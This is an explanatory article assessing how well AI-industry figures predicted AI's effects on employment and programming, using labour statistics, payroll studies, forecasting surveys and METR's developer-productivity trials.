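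Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a claim that is easier to score. In autumn 2016, while dividing his time between Google and the University of Toronto, he told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then allowed that it might take ten. Those periods ended in 2021 and autumn 2026.

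Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year, 4% more than the year before, and that radiology was the second-best-paid medical specialty. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, even though it used over 250 AI models in radiology.

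Hinton's claim was wrong as a forecast about the profession. He was closer on capability, because some systems matched or beat radiologists at reading particular kinds of scan within his ten years. He told the Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That distinction would not have helped a medical graduate who took his advice. A graduate who ignored that advice and began the usual five years of training in 2017 qualified in 2022, when hospitals were short of radiologists.

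### The recent warnings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most quoted warning in an interview that Axios published on 28 May 2025. According to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He urged companies and governments to stop "sugarcoating" the risk.

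Amodei made two predictions, one about unemployment and one about entry-level white-collar jobs, with the same deadline. The one-year end of his range passed in May 2026 with unemployment close to 4%, but both predictions stay open until May 2030. The unemployment prediction has a clear threshold, while the jobs prediction is vaguer because no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs, and "wipe out" could mean layoffs or vacancies that employers never advertise. Amodei also said "could" and gave no probability, so he could later describe his predictions as a warning that people heeded.

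Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, set a much shorter deadline. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. Khosla again gave a figure of 80% in July 2025, when he said on a podcast that AI would be able to do that share of any economically valuable job within five years. Both predictions are about tasks, so either could come true without anyone losing a job.

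Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear, but he set no date. He was more specific in a March 2021 essay, where he predicted that software would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and software was doing both long before March 2026.

For comparison, the table also includes Larry Fink's warning about the graduates of 2026. Fink runs the New York investment company BlackRock and is not a Silicon Valley insider.

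| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, autumn 2016 | Deep learning outdoes radiologists, so training should stop | Autumn 2021, or 2026 at the latest | More radiologists, on higher pay | Missed |
| Altman, March 2021 | Software reads legal documents and gives medical advice | March 2026 | Both are common | Met |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear | May 2030 | Much smaller declines among young workers | Deadline not yet reached |
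| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment of 10% to 20% | May 2030 | 4.0% | Deadline not yet reached |
| Khosla, July 2025 | AI can do 80% of any economically valuable job | July 2030 | Not yet | Deadline not yet reached |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI fully automates most white-collar tasks | August 2027 | Not yet | Deadline not yet reached |
| Fink, 2026 | New graduates' highest unemployment in years | Summer 2026 | No spike that summer | Missed |

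The only prediction in the table that has come true is about capability. Nearly all the large claims about employment are still open, so the table can't show whether insiders forecast jobs accurately. Labour market data can at least show how much employment would still have to change for the open predictions to come true.

### Insiders who expected no such losses

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects predictions that AI will reduce jobs and argues that it increases the demand for labour. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying in 2026, "People talk about AI reducing jobs -- complete nonsense." In The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), he calls the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and accuses the chief executives who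 make such claims of having a "God complex". Amodei's claim was about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which is a far smaller number.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the more testable argument that until December 2025, AI had not been good enough to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting, and that firms were using it as an excuse for layoffs. If he is right, job losses before 2026 are weak evidence about AI in either direction, and the warnings could not be fairly tested until recently.

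Neither man is neutral, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. But they disagreed with Amodei, so there was no single insider forecast about jobs to score.

### Unemployment in autumn 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly below the 4.2% of May 2025, when Amodei spoke. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year.

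The unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so it could understate job losses, but by too little to account for losses on the scale Amodei warned of. The US labour force is roughly 170 million people. Counting all of the missing million as unemployed, including everyone who retired or left the country, would raise the rate to only about 4.6%.

For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, about ten million more people would have to be out of work, or about 250,000 more every month. A severe recession can raise unemployment that quickly, as it did when the rate doubled from 5% to 10% between December 2007 and October 2009. So the prediction could still come true, but that would now require a sudden break from the trend.

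In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay drawing on 18 months of the company's research. He wrote that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's model, than among workers whose jobs contain few. Lichtenberg also quotes McCrory's forecast that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027.

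McCrory's finding is more credible because it contradicts his chief executive. However, his comparison of unemployment between occupations would miss much of AI's effect if AI mainly stops companies from hiring beginners. US labour statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job are not counted under any occupation.

### New graduates

A hiring slowdown should affect graduates looking for a first job before anyone else. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, then fell to 5.2% in the third quarter, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

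AI can't explain the whole rise. Olson (2026) reports in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* that new graduates' unemployment rate rose above the average worker's in early 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT. Until then, it had been lower for as long as records existed. By mid-2026 the gap was the widest on record, so something has continued to hurt new graduates, and AI may be part of the cause.

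Fairlie and Wu tested this on the first graduating class to look for work after AI became common in offices. They used the government's monthly household survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 through June, July and August 2026. Graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the same months in the four previous years. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young workers without a degree.

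Neither comparison showed a significant increase. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. This raised the rate by nearly two points, but they still found no significant rise in 2026. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse but weaker evidence against a small effect, because a household survey reaches a limited number of new graduates each month.

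Graduates can also avoid unemployment by taking worse jobs. The New York Fed found that 42.5% of recent graduates were in occupations that don't usually require a degree, slightly more than in the previous quarter. The bank warns that such jobs aren't necessarily badly paid or unskilled. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that employment has grown in the occupations young graduates tend to enter, but that over three years the share of graduates in jobs that don't need a degree has risen slightly.

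### The payroll evidence on young workers

The strongest evidence that people have already lost jobs to AI comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed data from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and divided them into five groups.

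Across all ages, they found no widespread job loss. Total employment in the sample grew about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It grew about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

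This gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where they use it more to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, than at what people learn by experience.

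Critics have suggested other causes for the gap, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates hurting some industries more than others. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening well after interest rates had peaked.

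Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede some objections in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary published with the paper. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the analysis. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

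*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found a similar decline in early-career employment in Denmark, but no link between the decline and whether a worker's own firm had adopted AI. This raises further doubt about AI's role, because firms that used AI should have cut back more if it were the main cause. Firms that hadn't adopted it may have been holding off on hiring in anticipation, but that is harder to prove.

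The American gap widened by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030. Even if AI caused all of it, that would be serious but short of the half that Amodei mentioned. The actual fall in jobs so far is smaller still, at 11% in three and a half years. For his prediction to come true, change would have to be faster than the payroll data have yet shown. He expects it to be, because he thinks AI will soon be far more capable.

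Hiring at the largest technology companies has already changed by about as much as his warning describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with at most a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at 15 top firms in late 2025, down from 15% in both 2019 and 2023. However, these figures are shares of new hires rather than numbers of jobs, and the firms employ a small part of the white-collar workforce. The institute's median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040.

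### Layoffs and the spread of AI among firms

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give publicly. In 2025 it recorded about 1.2 million cuts. Employers attributed about 55,000 of them, or less than 5%, to AI.

That count could be too high or too low. A company may attribute layoffs to AI when it is correcting a hiring mistake, which Altman called "AI washing" in February 2026. Another may replace staff with software and call it restructuring. Layoff counts also leave out vacancies that companies never posted, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found most of the change.

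Workers' own reports give a much higher number than announced cuts. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of the whole workforce would be around five million people. But that figure is based on fewer than 40 respondents, and a worker may not know why an employer eliminated a job. The true number is probably between the announced cuts and this estimate, but that range is too wide to support firm conclusions.

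About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Individual workers adopted it faster, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of them use it. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot counts as a user, but this kind of use rarely changes how many people the company needs. Slow adoption by firms is one reason the effects on jobs have been small so far, so those effects could grow as more firms adopt AI, even if it stopped improving.

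### Why automating tasks need not remove a job

Huang accuses other chief executives of "conflating jobs with tasks". The distinction is standard in labour economics.

A hypothetical firm has ten analysts who write market reports. Each report takes four hours, split into ten tasks of 24 minutes, so an analyst working 40 hours a week finishes ten reports and the firm sells 100 a week. AI then takes over six of the tasks completely, which cuts the human work per report to 1.6 hours.

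| Situation | Reports sold per week | Human hours per report | Total hours | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 4.0 | 400 | 10 |
| After AI, fixed demand | 100 | 1.6 | 160 | 4 |
| After AI, demand rises 2.5 times | 250 | 1.6 | 400 | 10 |
| After AI, demand triples | 300 | 1.6 | 480 | 12 |

If customers want only 100 reports, six analysts lose their jobs. But each report now costs less to produce, so the firm can cut its price and may sell more. If it sells 250, nobody loses a job, and if it sells 300, it hires two more people. In general, if AI takes over a share *a* of the working time and demand grows by a factor *D*, the number of workers is multiplied by *D* × (1 − *a*). Employment stays the same when *D* equals 1 ÷ (1 − *a*).

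That condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. With 60% of the work automated, demand must grow to 2.5 times its original level, and with 90% automated, to ten times. People might buy ten times as much software if it cost a tenth as much, but they are unlikely to want ten times as many tax returns.

The example leaves out the time someone must spend checking the AI's work for mistakes. If checking takes 24 minutes per report, the firm needs five analysts instead of four to meet the same demand. The example also treats the analysts as interchangeable. If juniors used to do the six automated tasks, the firm might keep its senior staff busy with 250 reports and stop hiring beginners. The loss would then fall entirely on young workers and would not be visible in total employment, much as in the ADP data.

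Radiology combines both effects. Hinton's prediction was about one task, reading images, which took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a study Mousa cites. They spent the rest on procedures, teaching and talking to patients and other doctors. Hospitals have also ordered more scans as scanning became quicker.

McCrory explains the calm labour market in a similar way. He calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged", meaning a system can be excellent at one task and poor at the next. In the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, he found no job for which Claude handles every task.

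Amodei answers this kind of argument by saying that AI differs from earlier machines. In a January 2026 essay he called it a "general labor substitute for humans". When earlier machines took over some tasks, people moved to others, but they can't do that if AI can also learn those tasks and any new ones that appear. In the example, once AI does all ten tasks, more demand doesn't create any work for analysts. His argument is sound if AI becomes that general. Employment figures up to 2026 can't refute it, because AI had not become that general by then. They do show that fewer jobs were lost in the earlier stages than many people feared.

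### What economists, AI staff and superforecasters expected

Karger and colleagues collected forecasts by survey between October 2025 and February 2026 for a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in March 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusual accuracy) and members of the public.

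The main measure was labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025 and has been falling for two decades, mostly because the population is ageing. Respondents made two forecasts, one overall and one assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The paper mostly groups company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

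| Group (median forecast) | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | About 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |

The AI experts' median forecast for 2030 was almost identical to the economists'. If AI company staff generally shared Amodei's view, it should have been much more pessimistic. The sample is too small to be sure, since only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and the policy researchers' answers may have made the combined forecast less pessimistic. The result still gives some reason to doubt that AI company employees generally share their chief executives' views.

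Participation also differs from unemployment, because people who lose a job and look for another still count as participants. The median economist expected unemployment of about 5% in 2030, or about 6% in a rapid-progress scenario where AI outperforms every paralegal and customer service agent. Even the higher forecast is little more than half the lowest figure in Amodei's range. Economists gave the rapid-progress scenario a 14% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

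The economists were more pessimistic about the longer term. They thought rapid progress would lower participation to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about ten million lost jobs, to AI. Amodei's 10% unemployment rate implies a similar number of extra unemployed people, but twenty years earlier.

Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about how a very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Early access to new systems helps insiders predict AI's progress, but they have no obvious advantage in predicting its economic effects over economists, who study how earlier technologies spread. None of the forecast dates has arrived yet, so nobody can say which group was more accurate.

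### How the tone changed in 2026

By mid-2026 some executives sounded less certain. Altman said he had expected more job displacement by then. In May Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them ten times as productive. This is the optimistic case in the example above, and it holds only if customers want about ten times as much of what those workers produce.

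He soon became less optimistic. In June he argued that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. He told ABC News that AI could bring economic growth of 5% to 10% a year together with unemployment of 10% to 20%, and again mentioned the possible loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He kept the same numbers even though his explanation of how AI affects work had changed.

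That month he also answered critics who called his warnings a form of marketing. In a Bloomberg interview reported by The News International, he said he discusses remedies in every interview and that his January essay has five pages on the difference between tasks and jobs. He blamed social media for reducing his views to clips a few seconds long. He said his message was that "no doom is coming" but that people should prepare, and that he was "still of the same order of concern".

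He was right that Huang's criticism overlooked what he had written. But distinguishing tasks from jobs doesn't make his forecast milder, because 10% unemployment means that people have lost jobs.

Amodei's deadline has become less clear as the warning has been repeated. In November 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) still gave the period as "within the next five years", which would end in late 2031. His prediction should be judged by the original date, May 2030, because a five-year deadline that restarts with each repetition can never expire.

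## Coding: the share written by AI and the effect on programmers' work

On 10 March 2025, less than three months before his warning about office jobs, Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. Those deadlines fell on 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026.

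*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations transcript, shows that Amodei was more confident that AI would write 90% of code than that it would write all of it. He said "I think we'll be there" about the 90%, but only that we "may be in a world" where AI writes everything. Fortune (2025) left out this hedge in a photo caption stating that AI would be writing all code a year later. Amodei also said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure, though he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually.

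### Whose code?

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about employment in general, so most listeners would have thought of programmers everywhere, and Fortune reported the claim as covering all code. But he introduced it as something "we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic alone.

About seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, and Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

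Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) quotes that exchange and disputes the claim. It estimates, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, that AI wrote about half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included single-use scripts.

The share of Anthropic's code written by AI then rose quickly. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson put it at 70% to 90% in January 2026. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, put it at "pretty much 100%". According to measurements in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026.

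A footnote there says that Anthropic's leaders had been quoting 90% or more because they were including scripts and experimental code. It adds that ordinary software tools, not people, produced some of the lines that Anthropic couldn't attribute to Claude. If such tools produced 10% of all merged lines, Claude's 80% would be about 89% of the code that people and AI wrote (80 ÷ 90).

Other leading companies were further behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Microsoft reported about 30% in April 2025, and Nolan reports a similar figure for Salesforce. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code, but one person's experience is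 weak evidence of a company's average.

Outside the AI industry, the share is lower and harder to measure. Fortune (2026) put it at 20% to 40% in most other businesses in January 2026. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,149 programmers and managers, who estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a share of 47% from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

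A study published in Science in January 2026 measured AI use from public code rather than programmers' own estimates. The researchers trained software to recognise AI-written functions and found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US programmers. Their data ended in 2024, so the figure is a baseline for Amodei's prediction but can't be used to test it.

| Whose code | Near the September 2025 deadline | Latest figure | Verdict on 90% | Pace ratio |
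|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% (Redwood Research) | 90% or more, 2026 (Anthropic) | Met or narrowly missed | About 0.9 or above |
| Anthropic, merged code | About 50% (Redwood Research) | Over 80%, May 2026 (Anthropic) | Missed | 0.6 at most |
| Google, new code | 50% (EconoTimes) | 75%, April 2026 (EconoTimes) | Missed | Below 0.45 |
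| Programmers everywhere | 42% for 2025 as a whole (EconoTimes) | 47%, 2026 (Cross) | Missed | Below 0.4 |

The best case for Amodei's prediction counts only Anthropic's code and includes scripts that nobody kept. Most people who heard the prediction would not have understood it that way. For merged code, which is what programmers usually mean, his prediction was off by several months at Anthropic and by more than a year everywhere else.

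The figures for programmers everywhere may understate AI's share of code in late 2026. A survey that averages people's answers gives the same weight to someone who writes fifty lines a week as to someone whose AI agents produce thousands a day. Anthropic notes that GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 but 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is about fourteen times the 2025 rate, and the number of programmers did not grow that much, so AI probably made many of the extra commits. This growth came after Amodei's deadline, so it doesn't change the verdict on his prediction.

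Redwood Research guessed that his range of three to six months meant a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of code within six months. On that guess, his Brier score for merged code at Anthropic is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%.

He was right about the direction, and few outsiders would have predicted it. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, and more than 80% fifteen months later. His pace ratio at Anthropic is similar to Brin's for driverless cars, but his deadline was so short that the delay was months instead of years. A company that had prepared for AI to write most of its code by late 2025 would have been less than a year early.

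Inside information probably helped Amodei. Anthropic had been using Claude Code internally before releasing a preview in February 2025, a few weeks before he spoke, and Cherny told Nolan that it "just immediately took off" among staff. Amodei doesn't claim to have foreseen this much earlier. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI in general had improved about as fast as he expected, to within a year or two, but that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code".

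### Other predictions about programmers

Emad Mostaque said in July 2023 that there would be no programmers in five years, which puts his deadline at July 2028. He was running Stability AI at the time, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and is a borderline insider because the company had Silicon Valley investors. His prediction has plainly not come true so far if a programmer is someone whose job is to produce software. But if the word means someone who types code by hand, some teams already have almost none. Cherny said in January 2026 that he hadn't made even small edits himself for more than two months.

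Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in January 2025 that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. "Mid-level" has no exact definition, but Anthropic's description of its own staff suggests a standard. Its new engineers carry out tasks that someone else has specified, while more experienced ones receive a goal and work out the approach. On the most open-ended tasks, Anthropic's model Claude succeeded without correction in about 26% of sessions in November 2025 and 76% in May 2026. By that standard, Zuckerberg's prediction was about half a year too early. The measure is imperfect because another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

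| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostaque, July 2023 | No programmers | July 2028 | Companies still employ them | Deadline not yet reached |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Roughly true from mid-2026 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026, less elsewhere | Missed |
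| Schmidt, April 2025, for the industry | AI replaces the vast majority of programmers | April 2026 | Most programmers still have jobs | Missed |
| Kevin Scott of Microsoft, April 2025 | AI generates 95% of code | April 2030 | About half, by survey | Deadline not yet reached |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all of software engineering from start to finish | January 2027 | Not yet | Deadline not yet reached |

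The one-year prediction that Schmidt reported was the least accurate because it was about people's jobs, and employment had fallen by only about a tenth even among the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Amodei's January 2026 prediction, made at the World Economic Forum in Davos, is harder to meet than his earlier one because it covers the whole job. International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026) reports a measure that comes close to testing it. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the research and development work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. People were involved in all of that work.

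### Why the share of code says little about work replaced

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May but led only about a quarter of its research and development work three months later. Lines of code are easy to count, but they vary widely in difficulty and value. An engineer might spend an afternoon finding the one line that crashes a payment system, while an AI writes a thousand lines for a chart of little value.

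The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much of programmers' work AI has replaced. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand and an AI takes over 90 of them, its share is 90% and most of her typing is gone. If she keeps writing all 100 and the AI adds 900 lines of dashboards and one-off scripts that she wouldn't otherwise have written, its share is also 90%, but it has replaced none of her work. A real company is somewhere between these two cases.

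The second case is common. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI systems, gives examples from his own workplace, such as redoing a project's whole statistical analysis to check one result. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic counts the fixes among work that would not otherwise have happened, so they did not save it four years of salary.

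Programmers also spend much of their time on work other than writing code. If coding takes up a share *b* of a job and AI makes coding *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *b*) + *b*/*s*) times faster, provided the mix of work stays the same. If coding is half the job, making it ten times faster makes the whole job about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the job's speed.

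More code can also take longer to check. Anthropic says that human review became a bottleneck as its engineers merged more code, and it now has Claude review every proposed change before merging. It calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, which leaves people to find the rest.

In October 2026, Pichai said that the percentage of code written by AI was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality, according to *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA* (Fraga, 2026).

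### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment that measured productivity directly and tested how well people could judge it. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it contained more than a million lines of code.

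The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not make them look more productive by generating more code. They were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

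The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. They gave both groups details of the projects and programmers, and paid them according to their accuracy. The machine learning experts included staff of leading AI companies as well as academics, so their forecast came partly from insiders.

| Forecast or result | Change in time when AI was allowed | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
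|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

AI slowed the programmers down, although all the forecasters had expected it to save time. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few programmers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown, however, would be far from any of the forecasts.

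After weeks of working both with and without AI, the programmers still thought it had made them faster. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so their mistake was specifically about AI's effect and not about estimating in general.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. Some found working with it less tiring, which may be why it felt faster. Becker and colleagues could not establish whether that contributed to the slowdown.

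Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, so inexperience might have slowed them, but Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had used it, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They warned that AI might still save time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon save time even on mature projects. The trial is still good evidence about human judgement, but its speed figures are for tools that are now obsolete.

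### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original group, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time taken by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one, so both results are consistent with no effect.

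METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The experiment therefore left out the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave programmers less reason to take part. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

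A reanalysis of METR's data gives some support to that explanation. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help substantially. If programmers held back the tasks with the largest expected gains from the experiment, the average would be too low. But a 12% gain on the favourable tasks that remained is still small compared with what AI company staff were reporting.

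### What staff surveys can show

The AI Futures Project reports an Anthropic survey in which the median member of technical staff said AI had doubled their coding speed. Anthropic then polled 130 research staff in March 2026, after they had gained access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much as they would have without AI. The first figure measures coding speed and the second measures total output, so they don't show that the benefit doubled between the surveys.

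METR's first trial gives a reason to discount such answers. Its programmers believed AI had cut their working time to 80% of what it would otherwise have been, when it had raised it to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 ÷ 80). If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported doubling would really be a gain of about 1.3 times, and a reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7 times. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI than METR's programmers had, and the tools have improved. Anthropic itself expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

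Surveys of this kind show which tools people prefer, which tasks they hand over, and whether the same people's opinions change over time. They can't establish how much AI raises productivity, because someone who always uses it has to imagine how long the work would have taken without it. People may also count work they would never have done otherwise. Anthropic's employees have another reason for optimism, because their company sells the product.

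Kwa tried to avoid relying on opinions by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI didn't speed up their other work, and that a standard economic formula describes how coding and other work combine to produce research output. Under that formula, if code output rises by a factor *M* and coding took up a share *b* of the time, research output rises by a factor of *M* to the power *b*, which here is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

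That is higher than the maximum of 2 in the earlier calculation because Kwa's formula allows for researchers doing more of the tasks that now take less effort. He argues that Anthropic's staff must have changed their mix of work in this way, since their code output could not otherwise have risen eightfold.

Kwa's weakest assumption is that new code is as valuable as old code. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote more lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. Adjusting for that lowers his estimate to about 2, and it could be lower still if some of the new code has little value. His best guess is 2.5, though he notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

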